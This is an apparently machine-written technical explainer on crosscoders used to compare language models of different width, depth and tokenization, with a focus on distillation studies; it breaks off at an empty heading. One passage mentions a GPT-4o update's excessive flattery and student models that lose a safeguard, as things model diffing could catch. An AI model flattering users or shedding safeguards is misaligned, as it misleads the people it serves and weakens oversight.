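# Crosscoders for comparing neural networks of different width, depth and architecture

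## Sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and distillation

A crosscoder describes the insides of several neural networks, or of several layers within one network, with a single list of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name in the input text, such as French, a refusal, or the word "Wait" in a chain of reasoning. Crosscoders come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a network produce its outputs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

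Early users of crosscoders mostly compared a language model with a further-trained copy of itself, so the two networks had the same shape. Networks of different shapes are harder to compare, but such pairs are common because developers routinely use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher).

### Activations, width and depth

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

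$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. An activation is the network's vector at one layer for one token. The network's width, $d$, is the number of entries in that vector, and its depth, $L$, is the number of layers.

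*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes a student and teacher that differ in width but not depth. The student, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has about 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1536. The teacher, its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, has a width of 3584. Both have 28 layers. Yu and colleagues also distil Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, from a 4-billion-parameter teacher with 36.

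Two networks' activations are not necessarily comparable just because they have the same width. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a network's whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a network that behaves exactly as before. So if two networks have separate origins, there is no reason to expect the 700th number in one's activation to represent the same thing as the 700th number in the other's. A further-trained copy, however, keeps the original's coordinates. Yu and colleagues found that distillation moved their students' activations by only 7 to 12% of their length.

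### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single number in an activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't read concepts directly from individual numbers. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap a little.

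Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They built a tiny network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then reconstructs the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when features were active most of the time. When features were rarely active, it represented more of them, no longer all at right angles. These features interfere, so one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. But rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small false signals.

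It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Numbers with mixed meanings can arise even where a network has room for every feature. The theory of superposition inspired the methods below, but they can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove the theory.

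The standard method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It assumes that an activation $a$ is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from data:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ turns the activation into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero. The decoder $W_{dec}$ turns the list into an approximate activation $\hat a$. Column $i$ of the decoder is the direction of feature $i$. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation has dimensions. A researcher (or another language model) names a feature by looking at the passages on which the feature fires most strongly.

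Training has to reward accurate reconstruction and also keep the list of active features sparse. The original method does the second with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active features. Because the penalty grows with strength, training also pushes every strength below its proper value. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$.

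TopK uses the same number of features for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer. In the paper's tests, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest strength kept in each batch, averaged over batches. On two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average sparsity.

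Barez and colleagues report that when an SAE is trained twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur. An SAE can also absorb a general feature into a specific one. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay off for the word "short" because the feature for that word already encodes its first letter. If a researcher trained one SAE on the student and another on the teacher, then tried to match their features, many of the mismatches would therefore come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

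### One dictionary for several activation spaces

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one list from the start. Let $m$ run over the activation spaces to describe. Each $m$ might be a layer of one network, or one layer from each of several networks. For a given token, collect the activation $a^m$ from every space. Each space has its own encoder, which turns $a^m$ into a list of $D$ numbers, $D$ being the size of the dictionary. The crosscoder adds these lists together and applies the ReLU:

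$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{enc}^m\, a^m + b_{enc}\Big)$$

The result is one set of feature strengths for all the spaces. Each space then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that space's activation from the shared strengths:

$$\hat a^m = W_{dec}^m\, f + b_{dec}^m$$

A feature therefore has a single strength on each token but a separate direction in every space. Training minimises the total rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

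$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert W_{dec,i}^m \rVert$$

where $W_{dec,i}^m$ is the direction of feature $i$ in space $m$ and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts. The decoder lengths are in the penalty to close a loophole. Without them, training could halve every strength, double every decoder vector, and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

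The penalty deliberately adds up the decoder vector lengths space by space. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 in one network and 0.1 in another. The lengths sum to 1.1, whereas the two vectors joined into one would have a length of about 1.005. Dropping the small vector therefore lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joined length by only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, note that summing encourages features that belong to only one network, which helps when looking for differences. Summing can also create false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the penalty can erase a network's decoder vector for a feature that the network does have.

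Their alternative is a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks features by strength times summed decoder length and keeps only the highest-ranked. Yu and colleagues use this version with a dictionary of 32,768 features and an average of 50 active per token, so they keep the top 204,800 entries in each batch of 4,096 tokens.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers or networks if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who counted a feature as the same in two layers if it had the same direction in both. Of these two criteria, only the crosscoder's applies to networks of different width, since directions in a 1536-dimensional space and a 3584-dimensional space can't be directly compared.

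The original note, presented as preliminary work, proposed three uses for crosscoders. The first was to find features that a network spreads over several layers, which an SAE on any single layer would capture only in part. The second was to simplify diagrams of how features cause one another. In a made-up example with three features that persist through the layers, separate SAEs would list 13 features and an ideal crosscoder would list three. The third was model diffing, which means finding differences between two networks, much as programmers review the changes to a piece of software instead of rereading all of it. For this, Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model, and also tried a crosscoder on three models of increasing size. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, later applied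 the method to models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

### Kinds of distillation

In its classic form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made standard, distillation works on outputs. For each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student trains to reproduce the whole distribution instead of just the correct answer. A temperature $\tau$ usually softens the distribution first. With raw scores $z_i$, the softened probabilities are

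$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

so a higher $\tau$ makes the teacher's less likely choices more visible. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *Quantum Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which surveys the classical methods before turning to quantum ones, lists this as response-based distillation.

Many developers fine-tune the student on text the teacher wrote, without using the teacher's probabilities. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), for example, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explains whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and small Phi-3 and Qwen-Coder models train on the explanations. The R1-Distill models, also trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, are named after this procedure.

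Distillation on hidden states, or feature-based distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's internal representations as well as its outputs. The "features" here are whole internal representations, not dictionary entries. *Quantum Knowledge Distillation* gives FitNets as the prominent example, where the teacher's intermediate states serve as "hints" for the student. The designer has to choose in advance which teacher layer to pair with which student layer, and has to bridge any difference in width. The other kinds of distillation don't require this choice, and they don't constrain how the student internally computes the right outputs.

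In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, the teacher scores every token of it, and the student is trained to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. Yu and colleagues used four answers to each of 64 mathematics problems per training step. Their loss was the KL divergence $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$ between the student's next-token distribution $q$ and the teacher's $p$, approximated on the student's 16 most probable tokens. The method is attractive because it corrects the student on text it actually produces, including its mistakes, and not only on a teacher's polished text. The developers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have adopted it.

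### What a student gains, keeps or loses

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, distillation from one teacher of the same size raised the student's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 41.6% to 56.6%. The student may have acquired something from the teacher that it had lacked, or it may have already had everything it needed and learned to use it at better moments. These explanations make different predictions about where distillation will stop helping, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. A list of the student's features could, at least in principle, because only the first explanation implies features that the student lacked before training.

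Comparing models' internals is also useful for safety, because ordinary evaluations only test for behaviour that somebody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that comparing internals can reveal differences nobody anticipated. They suggest it might have flagged the excessive flattery in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before release, though no one ran such a comparison. The same reasoning applies to a student model that picks up a habit from its teacher that no test covers, or loses a safeguard it used to have.

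Yu and colleagues train each of their main crosscoders on three networks at once: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. Comparing the finished student with its teacher shows only what the two have in common. To see what the student gained or lost, they also need the student from before distillation.

A crosscoder's formulas allow the activation spaces to have different widths, but they don't determine which activations to use. For example, layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen3 student could be matched to layer 14 of the 36-layer teacher by counting from the input, layer 18 by proportion, or layer 22 by counting back from the output. Yu and colleagues matched layers by proportion. Lindsey and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that researchers may not know which layers of very different models are analogous, and suggested having the crosscoder cover many layers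 of each model. Can one dictionary align two networks of different width and depth if the researcher doesn't know which layers match?

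## Putting activations of different widths into one dictionary

A crosscoder can take activations of different widths because each network has its own encoder and decoder, and no step adds a student vector to a teacher vector or subtracts one from the other. The networks share only the numbering of the features. For example, feature 812 is row 812 of both encoders and column 812 of both decoders, but the student's row can be shorter than the teacher's.

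Take widths of 1536 and 3584, as in two of the student–teacher pairs that Yu and colleagues studied, and their dictionary of 32,768 features. The matrices then have these shapes:

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1536 numbers | 3584 numbers |
| Encoder | 32,768 × 1536 | 32,768 × 3584 |
| Decoder | 1536 × 32,768 | 3584 × 32,768 |
| Weights in both matrices | 100,663,296 | 234,881,024 |

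Both encoders produce a list of 32,768 numbers, whatever the width of the activation, so the crosscoder can add the two lists as usual.

A crosscoder for one layer pair has $2D(d_1+d_2)$ weights, where $D$ is the number of features. Here that comes to about 336 million, plus 37,888 biases. Two separate SAEs with 32,768 features each would together have the same number of weights, so sharing the dictionary adds none. Yu and colleagues' main crosscoders also include a second copy of the student, which brings them to about 436 million weights.

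This is small by the standards of language models. In 32-bit precision, the weights, their gradients and the running averages kept for the Adam optimiser take up a little over 5 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor. But Yu and colleagues trained on about 400 million tokens, and storing the activations of one student layer and one teacher layer for all of them would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary four times as large, with 131,072 features, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took about 24 hours on one.

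When widths differ, researchers lose two tools that they use on networks of the same shape. One is the cosine between a feature's two decoder vectors, which Lindsey and colleagues used to check whether a fine-tuned model still represents a shared feature in the same direction as its base model. The other is the weight-sharing used by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who force a small set of features to have identical decoder vectors in both networks. This is impossible if the vectors have different dimensions, but the alternative they mention, sharing only the norms, would still work.

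### Giving each network a comparable scale

The practical obstacle is that the networks' activations can differ in magnitude. Training minimises a sum of squared errors, so if the teacher's activations have ten times the norm of the student's, a 20% error on the teacher adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a 20% error on the student. The crosscoder can then reach a low loss while barely reconstructing the student's activations. The difference in magnitude also biases the choice of active features, because the encoder sums the two networks' contributions before it picks the features, and the larger activation contributes more unless the encoder weights learn to compensate.

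Width alone produces a mild version of this. If entries have the same typical size in both networks, an activation's length grows with the square root of its width. The 3584-wide teacher's activations would be about 1.5 times as long as the 1536-wide student's, and its squared errors would count about 2.3 times as much.

Real differences in scale can be far larger, and they don't always favour the wider network. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models from different developers, each with between one and two billion parameters. Three are 2048 wide, and the fourth, Gemma-3-1B, is 1152. The median length of an activation differed between models by three orders of magnitude. When the researchers added up the four models' feature strengths to decide which features should be active, Gemma, the narrowest model, supplied 93% of the total.

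Even a single network can have this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of one model, they normalised each layer separately so that every layer would contribute comparably. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, rescales each one's activations for the same reason.

The usual remedy is to divide each network's activations by a constant $s_m$ before training. This is equivalent to leaving the activations alone and reweighting the loss:

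$$\sum_m \frac{\lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2}{s_m^2}$$

So a normalisation rule is a decision about how much each network counts, and different rules give different answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken scale each network's activations until their median length is $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$. For two networks of equal width $d$, this is $\sqrt{d}$, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size. For GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose widths are 2880 and 4096, the target is about 59. For widths of 1536 and 3584, it would be about 51. Giving both networks the same target balances the loss. If each network had its own target of $\sqrt{d_m}$ instead, the wider network in the second pair would again count 2.3 times as much. The exact value matters less, at least with a BatchTopK crosscoder, because doubling both networks' activations leaves the balance between them unchanged. With an L1 penalty,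 the value would also change the penalty's effective strength.

They also leave out of the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. This was necessary because some of Qwen3-8B's activations were up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text, and an activation ten times as long can produce a squared error a hundred times as large. If these activations were kept in the loss, a few unusual tokens would have a large influence on training.

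Yu and colleagues subtract each network's mean activation $\mu_m$ and then divide by a single number that makes the total variance 1:

$$\tilde a^m = \frac{a^m - \mu_m}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^m - \mu_m\rVert^2}}$$

With this rule, the average squared error on a network equals the fraction of its variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, so the reconstruction loss becomes $\sum_m (1 - \mathrm{FVE}_m)$. Leaving one more percentage point of variance unexplained then raises the loss by the same amount for the student as for the teacher, which gives "balanced" a clearer meaning than it has under the median rule.

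The difference shows up when a network's activations have a large constant part. Suppose one network adds the same vector of length 3 to every activation, and the part that varies between tokens has length about 1. Its activations are then about 3.2 units long. The median rule would shrink them accordingly, leaving the varying part with about a tenth of the variance it has in a network without the constant. This shrinks the varying part too much, because the decoder's bias can supply the constant and the features only have to reconstruct what varies. Subtracting the mean first avoids this error.

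Variance is an average of squares, so it is sensitive to outliers. Yu and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 512 tokens. If the first activation in each sequence were ten times as long as the rest, it would account for about 16% of the total squared length. If it were a hundred times as long, it would account for about 95%, and dividing by the total would shrink the activations of all the ordinary tokens almost to zero. A median would barely change in either case. Yu and colleagues leave out the first position of every sequence when they compute feature statistics. A researcher with a new pair of models could easily mask the outliers and subtract the mean before setting the variance to 1.

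*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant of these rules for its crosscoders, subtracting the mean and dividing by the root-mean-square length, estimated from a sample of 50,000 activations. For the outputs, it uses either a shared scale or separate scales. Another option is to rescale every activation to length 1, which removes the outliers completely but discards any information in the activation's original length. Ognev and colleagues criticize an earlier method, SPARC, for discarding this information.

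Giving each model's inputs the same scale doesn't guarantee that the models have equal influence on which features are chosen. When Ognev and colleagues calibrated their four models' inputs to a common size, the models' shares of the selection score still ranged from 7% to 40%, and Gemma's share went from the largest to the smallest. They solved this by normalising each model's list of feature strengths before adding the lists together. A standard crosscoder computes feature strengths only after summing the encoders' contributions, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, anyone training a crosscoder on a small student and a large teacher could measure how much each encoder contributes to the sum rather than assume that the contributions are equal.

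### Correcting a feature's share for width

After training, researchers usually judge which network a feature belongs to by the lengths of its decoder vectors. A feature that adds a long vector to the teacher's reconstruction and almost nothing to the student's belongs mainly to the teacher.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, turned this into a model attribution score (MAS), one network's share of a feature's total decoder norm. They compared a base model with two versions of it, one further trained on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. A feature that all three models use equally scores about one third for each. They measured decoder vectors with the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries), whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken use the L2 norm (the ordinary length). The choice made little difference for Shi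 and colleagues because their three models had the same width.

With unequal widths it does make a difference, because the L1 norm grows with the number of entries even when the length stays fixed. Take a vector of length $r$ that points in a random direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Its squared entries add up to $r^2$, so a typical entry has a size of about $r/\sqrt d$. The entries are roughly normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Adding up $d$ of them gives

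$$\lVert v \rVert_1 \approx d \cdot 0.8 \cdot \frac{r}{\sqrt d} = 0.8\, r\sqrt d$$

Now suppose a feature has decoder vectors of equal length in the student and the teacher. The square roots of 1536 and 3584 are about 39.2 and 59.9, so the teacher's share of the L1 norm would be

$$\frac{59.9}{39.2 + 59.9} \approx 0.60$$

even though the two networks use the feature equally. Yu and colleagues remove this bias by dividing each L1 norm by the square root of the network's width:

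$$\mathrm{MAS}_i^m = \frac{\lVert W_{dec,i}^m\rVert_1 / \sqrt{d_m}}{\sum_{m'} \lVert W_{dec,i}^{m'}\rVert_1 / \sqrt{d_{m'}}}$$

The square roots cancel and the teacher's share returns to 0.5.

An error of 0.10 can matter because researchers count features by comparing the score with a threshold. Yu and colleagues say that a network dominates a feature when its score exceeds 0.5. In a crosscoder with two copies of the student and one teacher, the teacher's decoder vector needs to be twice as long as each student's to pass that threshold if the score is corrected, but only 1.3 times as long if it isn't. Without the correction, many features that the student uses nearly as much as the teacher could be counted as the teacher's own, which would spoil a study of whether distillation transfers those features.

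The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the researcher has put the networks on the same overall scale, as Yu and colleagues do. If the researcher instead scaled each coordinate to a variance of 1, the teacher would have 2.3 times the student's total variance, and a feature that explains 1% of each network's variance would have a decoder vector 1.5 times as long in the teacher. Dividing the L1 norms by $\sqrt{d}$ would still leave the teacher with a share of 0.60.

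The correction also assumes that a feature's direction is spread over many coordinates. If the direction lies along a single coordinate in both networks, its L1 norm equals its length and doesn't grow with width. The correction then overshoots and gives the teacher a share of about 0.40. Most features are presumably far less concentrated than that, but some outlier activations do concentrate in a few coordinates. Ordinary length has neither the width bias nor this problem, so the relative decoder norm that Jiralerspong and Bricken use needs no width correction when the networks are on a common scale. A quick check would be to see whether the two measures agree on features near a threshold.

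### Capacity and interference

Normalisation weights the two networks equally in the loss, but the student still has fewer dimensions. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 21 features per dimension in a 1536-wide student and about 9 in a 3584-wide teacher. The feature directions must therefore overlap in both spaces, and more so in the student's.

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.026 for the student and 0.017 for the teacher. These overlaps add up when many features are active. If 50 equally strong features are active on a token and we measure one by projecting the activation onto its direction, the other 49 add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{49/d}$, about 18% of the feature's strength in the student and 12% in the teacher. Weak features are therefore harder to detect in the narrower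 network.

Trained directions aren't random, so it's natural to ask how much better a good arrangement could do. On average, very little. A mathematical result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the root-mean-square cosine between $D$ directions in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D-d}{d\,(D-1)}}$$

With 32,768 directions in the student's space, the minimum is about 0.025, barely below the random value. But training can put the overlaps between features that rarely occur together. The encoder can also learn to read a feature along a slightly different direction from the one in which the decoder writes it, which cancels some of the noise. And a small network may not represent the rarer features at all. The student's decoder vectors for those features would then be close to zero and cause no interference, and the features would appear in the crosscoder as exclusive to the teacher.

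Interference makes the student's activations harder to read, but the crosscoder may well reconstruct the teacher's less accurately, because both networks share the same limited set of active features. If 50 features are active on a token, the crosscoder must describe the student's 1536 numbers and the teacher's 3584 with the same 50 strengths. A larger network may represent more distinct things about a token, but the method doesn't give it more active features to describe them.

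Limited dictionary space also favours features that help reconstruct several networks. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature lowers the error in both networks, so when space is scarce it is worth twice as much as a feature exclusive to one. Its sparsity penalty is also twice as large, but any feature worth having lowers the error by more than it adds in penalty, so doubling both doubles the net gain.

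BatchTopK has a similar effect because its ranking also uses the summed decoder length. In a crosscoder with two copies of the student, a feature shared by all three networks counts three times, one shared by only the students counts twice, and one found only in the teacher counts once. Two thirds of the reconstruction loss also comes from the students, which are nearly identical. A feature that helps reconstruct only the teacher's activations therefore has to be unusually strong to be included.

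Yu and colleagues' crosscoders reconstructed the two wider teachers less well than the students, but reconstructed a teacher of the student's own width about as well as the student. This doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the equal-width teacher was a further-trained copy of the student and shared nearly all its features, whereas the wider teachers were different networks with several times as many parameters. Training a crosscoder on two unrelated networks of equal width and similar size would help separate these explanations.

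Averaging the fraction of variance explained over the networks would hide the imbalance, so it should be reported separately for each network. The imbalance also makes missing features harder to interpret. If the dictionary contains few features that belong only to the teacher, the teacher may have few of its own, or it may have many that were crowded out by other features. Training again with a larger dictionary or more active features per token would help distinguish these cases, though a larger dictionary needs proportionally more weights.

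### Matching tokens when the tokenizers differ

Everything so far assumes that the crosscoder receives two activations for the same piece of text, but networks from different developers usually split text into tokens differently. One network might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". After that, tokens at the same position in the two sequences no longer correspond to the same text.

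Jiralerspong and Bricken align the two models' tokens by comparing the text they spell out. Their algorithm goes through both token lists together, skipping whitespace and special tokens such as the markers between turns of a conversation. At each step it compares the next token from each list. If both spell the same text, it pairs their activations and moves on. If not, it starts a window of tokens in each list and keeps adding the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, until the text in the two windows matches.

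For "1989", the first windows compared are "1989" and "198", which differ. The second window is shorter, so it grows to include the next token, "9", and the two then match. Sometimes both windows have to grow. If one tokenizer split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and another split it into "unbel", "iev" and "able", the windows would match only once both covered the whole word.

When a match covers several tokens, the algorithm keeps only the activation at the last token of each window. Attention in these language models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "198" can't contain information about the "9" that follows, but the activation at "9" can draw on both. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last token captures the whole window. This is reasonable, but the two networks' activations are not perfectly equivalent, because one network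 has just read a token meaning 1989 and the other has just read a 9. A feature for the digit 9 might fire in only the second network and look exclusive to it, even though the difference comes from the tokenizers.

The algorithm rarely fails. On 1,000 texts from the researchers' mix of web pages and chat logs, it completely aligned 992 for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for the pair GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Seven of the failures in each pair were chat texts. Most failures involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji made of several code points, and line-drawing symbols. When a match fails, the algorithm keeps the matches it has already found and drops the rest of the text.

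A success rate above 99% means that the algorithm reached the end of the text. It doesn't mean that it used 99% of the tokens. Ognev and colleagues, who extended the method to four tokenizers at once, counted what was left:

- In 93.0% of matches, all four models had the text as a single token.
- The method kept between 91% and 93% of each model's tokens.
- Whitespace and special tokens accounted for 2 to 3% of the tokens. Most of the other losses came from the earlier tokens in longer windows.
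- Of about 11,500 chunks of text, only nine failed to align to the end, and the text dropped after those failures was 0.05% of the total.

The nine failures occurred because Ognev and colleagues give up on a match when a window grows past 16 tokens. Seven were words or phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several pieces that mean nothing separately. In the other two, a document identifier contained a run of 17 digits, and Qwen3 and Gemma give every digit its own token. These passages were rare because the corpus was English web text. The same algorithm could discard much more of a corpus written mostly in Khmer.

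The missing tokens are also a biased sample. Tokens that fall in the middle of a window come from words and numbers that at least one tokenizer splits, so rare names and long numbers lose more tokens than common words do. Skipping special tokens could matter more for distillation, because chat and reasoning models use them to mark where a turn begins and ends. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a student on its teacher's answers particularly changed features for the conversation format, including turn boundaries. A comparison that skipped the special tokens could have missed part of that change.

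Their students and teachers needed no token alignment because all the models in each crosscoder came from one family and read the same token sequences. Position 300 in the student therefore corresponded to position 300 in the teacher. This is usually true of token-by-token on-policy distillation, since the teacher has to score the tokens the student produced. It is also true whenever a researcher compares a student with its own earlier version. In distillation through text, however, the student can learn from a teacher's written answers even if the two use different tokenizers. The R1-Distill-Qwen models, for example, kept Qwen's tokenizer when they trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, which has its own. Yu and colleagues compared one of these students with other Qwen-based models. They would have had to match the tokens first to compare it with DeepSeek-R1.

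## Choosing which layer of each network to compare

Once the tokens are aligned, a two-network crosscoder still needs a layer from each network. The 28-layer student and 36-layer teacher studied by Yu and colleagues have 28 × 36 = 1,008 possible layer pairs. If each crosscoder takes about 24 hours to train, as in the experiments of Jiralerspong and Bricken, trying every pair on one processor would take almost three years. Researchers therefore pick a pair in advance or read many layers at once, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does. A poor pair can make a concept look exclusive to one network when the other computes it a few layers later.

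### What each rule assumes

Matching layers by index compares layer 14 of one network with layer 14 of the other. This would be right if both networks did the same things in the same order and the deeper one had its extra layers at the end. Counting back from the output would be right if the extra layers came at the start. Matching by relative depth, which pairs layer 14 of 28 with layer 18 of 36, would be right if the deeper network spread the same work evenly over more layers. When two networks have the same number of layers, all three rules give the same answer.

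A researcher can also measure how similar the layers are across networks and choose the most similar pair. This avoids the assumption about depth but assumes that the measure reflects the features a crosscoder would find, and two layers can be similar in ways that have little to do with those features. Some distillation methods match particular student layers to particular teacher layers during training. A researcher can reuse those pairs, assuming that training made the layers alike.

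### Evidence from 24 language models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares every layer of each of 24 open-weight models with every layer of the other 23. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

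The researchers gave every model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded each layer's activation at the last token of each text. For each text, they then found the ten other texts whose activations were closest by cosine distance. Two layers are similar, on this measure, if they agree about which texts are neighbours:

$$M(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big|\,U_k(x,f)\cap U_k(x,g)\,\big|$$

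Here $f$ and $g$ are the two layers, $\mathcal D$ is the set of texts, and $U_k(x,f)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ in layer $f$, with $k = 10$. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the layers share. The networks can have different widths because each distance is measured within a single layer. If the two layers' neighbours were unrelated, the expected score would be 10/2,047, or about 0.5%.

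One of the texts was an article about a training series for ice climbers. Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 shared seven of the article's ten neighbours with Gemma-2-9B's layer 20, and the Llama model's layer 30 shared six with the Gemma model's layer 40. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had no neighbours in common. Many of the early-layer neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so those layers may have been responding to something superficial. Wolfram and Schein found no such explanation for the later layers.

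The two layers in each pair aren't always at the same relative depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the early pair is at 0.31 and 0.48, while the late pair is at 0.94 and 0.95. Both early layers are 22 from the end and both late layers are 2 from the end, so counting back from the output matches both pairs exactly. This evidence comes from one text and two hand-picked pairs, so it doesn't show that counting back is the better rule, but it does show that two layers can agree well when their relative depths differ by 0.17.

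For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein put the scores into an affinity matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the similarity between layer $i$ of one model and layer $j$ of the other. High scores ran roughly along the diagonal, from the two first layers to the two last, and in every pair the most similar layers were at close to the same relative depth. Middle layers matched across models about as well as early and late ones did, which is reassuring for crosscoders, since most use middle layers.

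To test the pattern statistically, the researchers needed a definition of "diagonal" for matrices that aren't square. For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n \ge m$, their generalised diagonal contains the entries with

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

The researchers compared the average similarity inside this band with the average outside it. Neighbouring layers of a network have similar activations, so the matrix entries are not independent. The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap instead of an ordinary t-test, which assumes independence. The bootstrap cuts the matrix into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks and assembles randomly chosen blocks into a new matrix, which preserves local similarity but scrambles the large-scale pattern. They did this 100,000 times for each pair of models and counted how often a scrambled matrix had as large a gap between band and background as the real one.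 The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks, so the diagonal was significant for every pair.

But the band is too wide to show which rule is best. Its edges are the index rule ($i = j$) and the rule of counting back from the output ($i = j + n - m$), and the relative-depth rule always falls between them. For layer 14 of a 28-layer student, the band in a 36-layer teacher runs from layer 14 to layer 22. The evidence specifically for relative depth comes from where the highest scores fall, which the bootstrap doesn't test.

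### Where relative depth works less well

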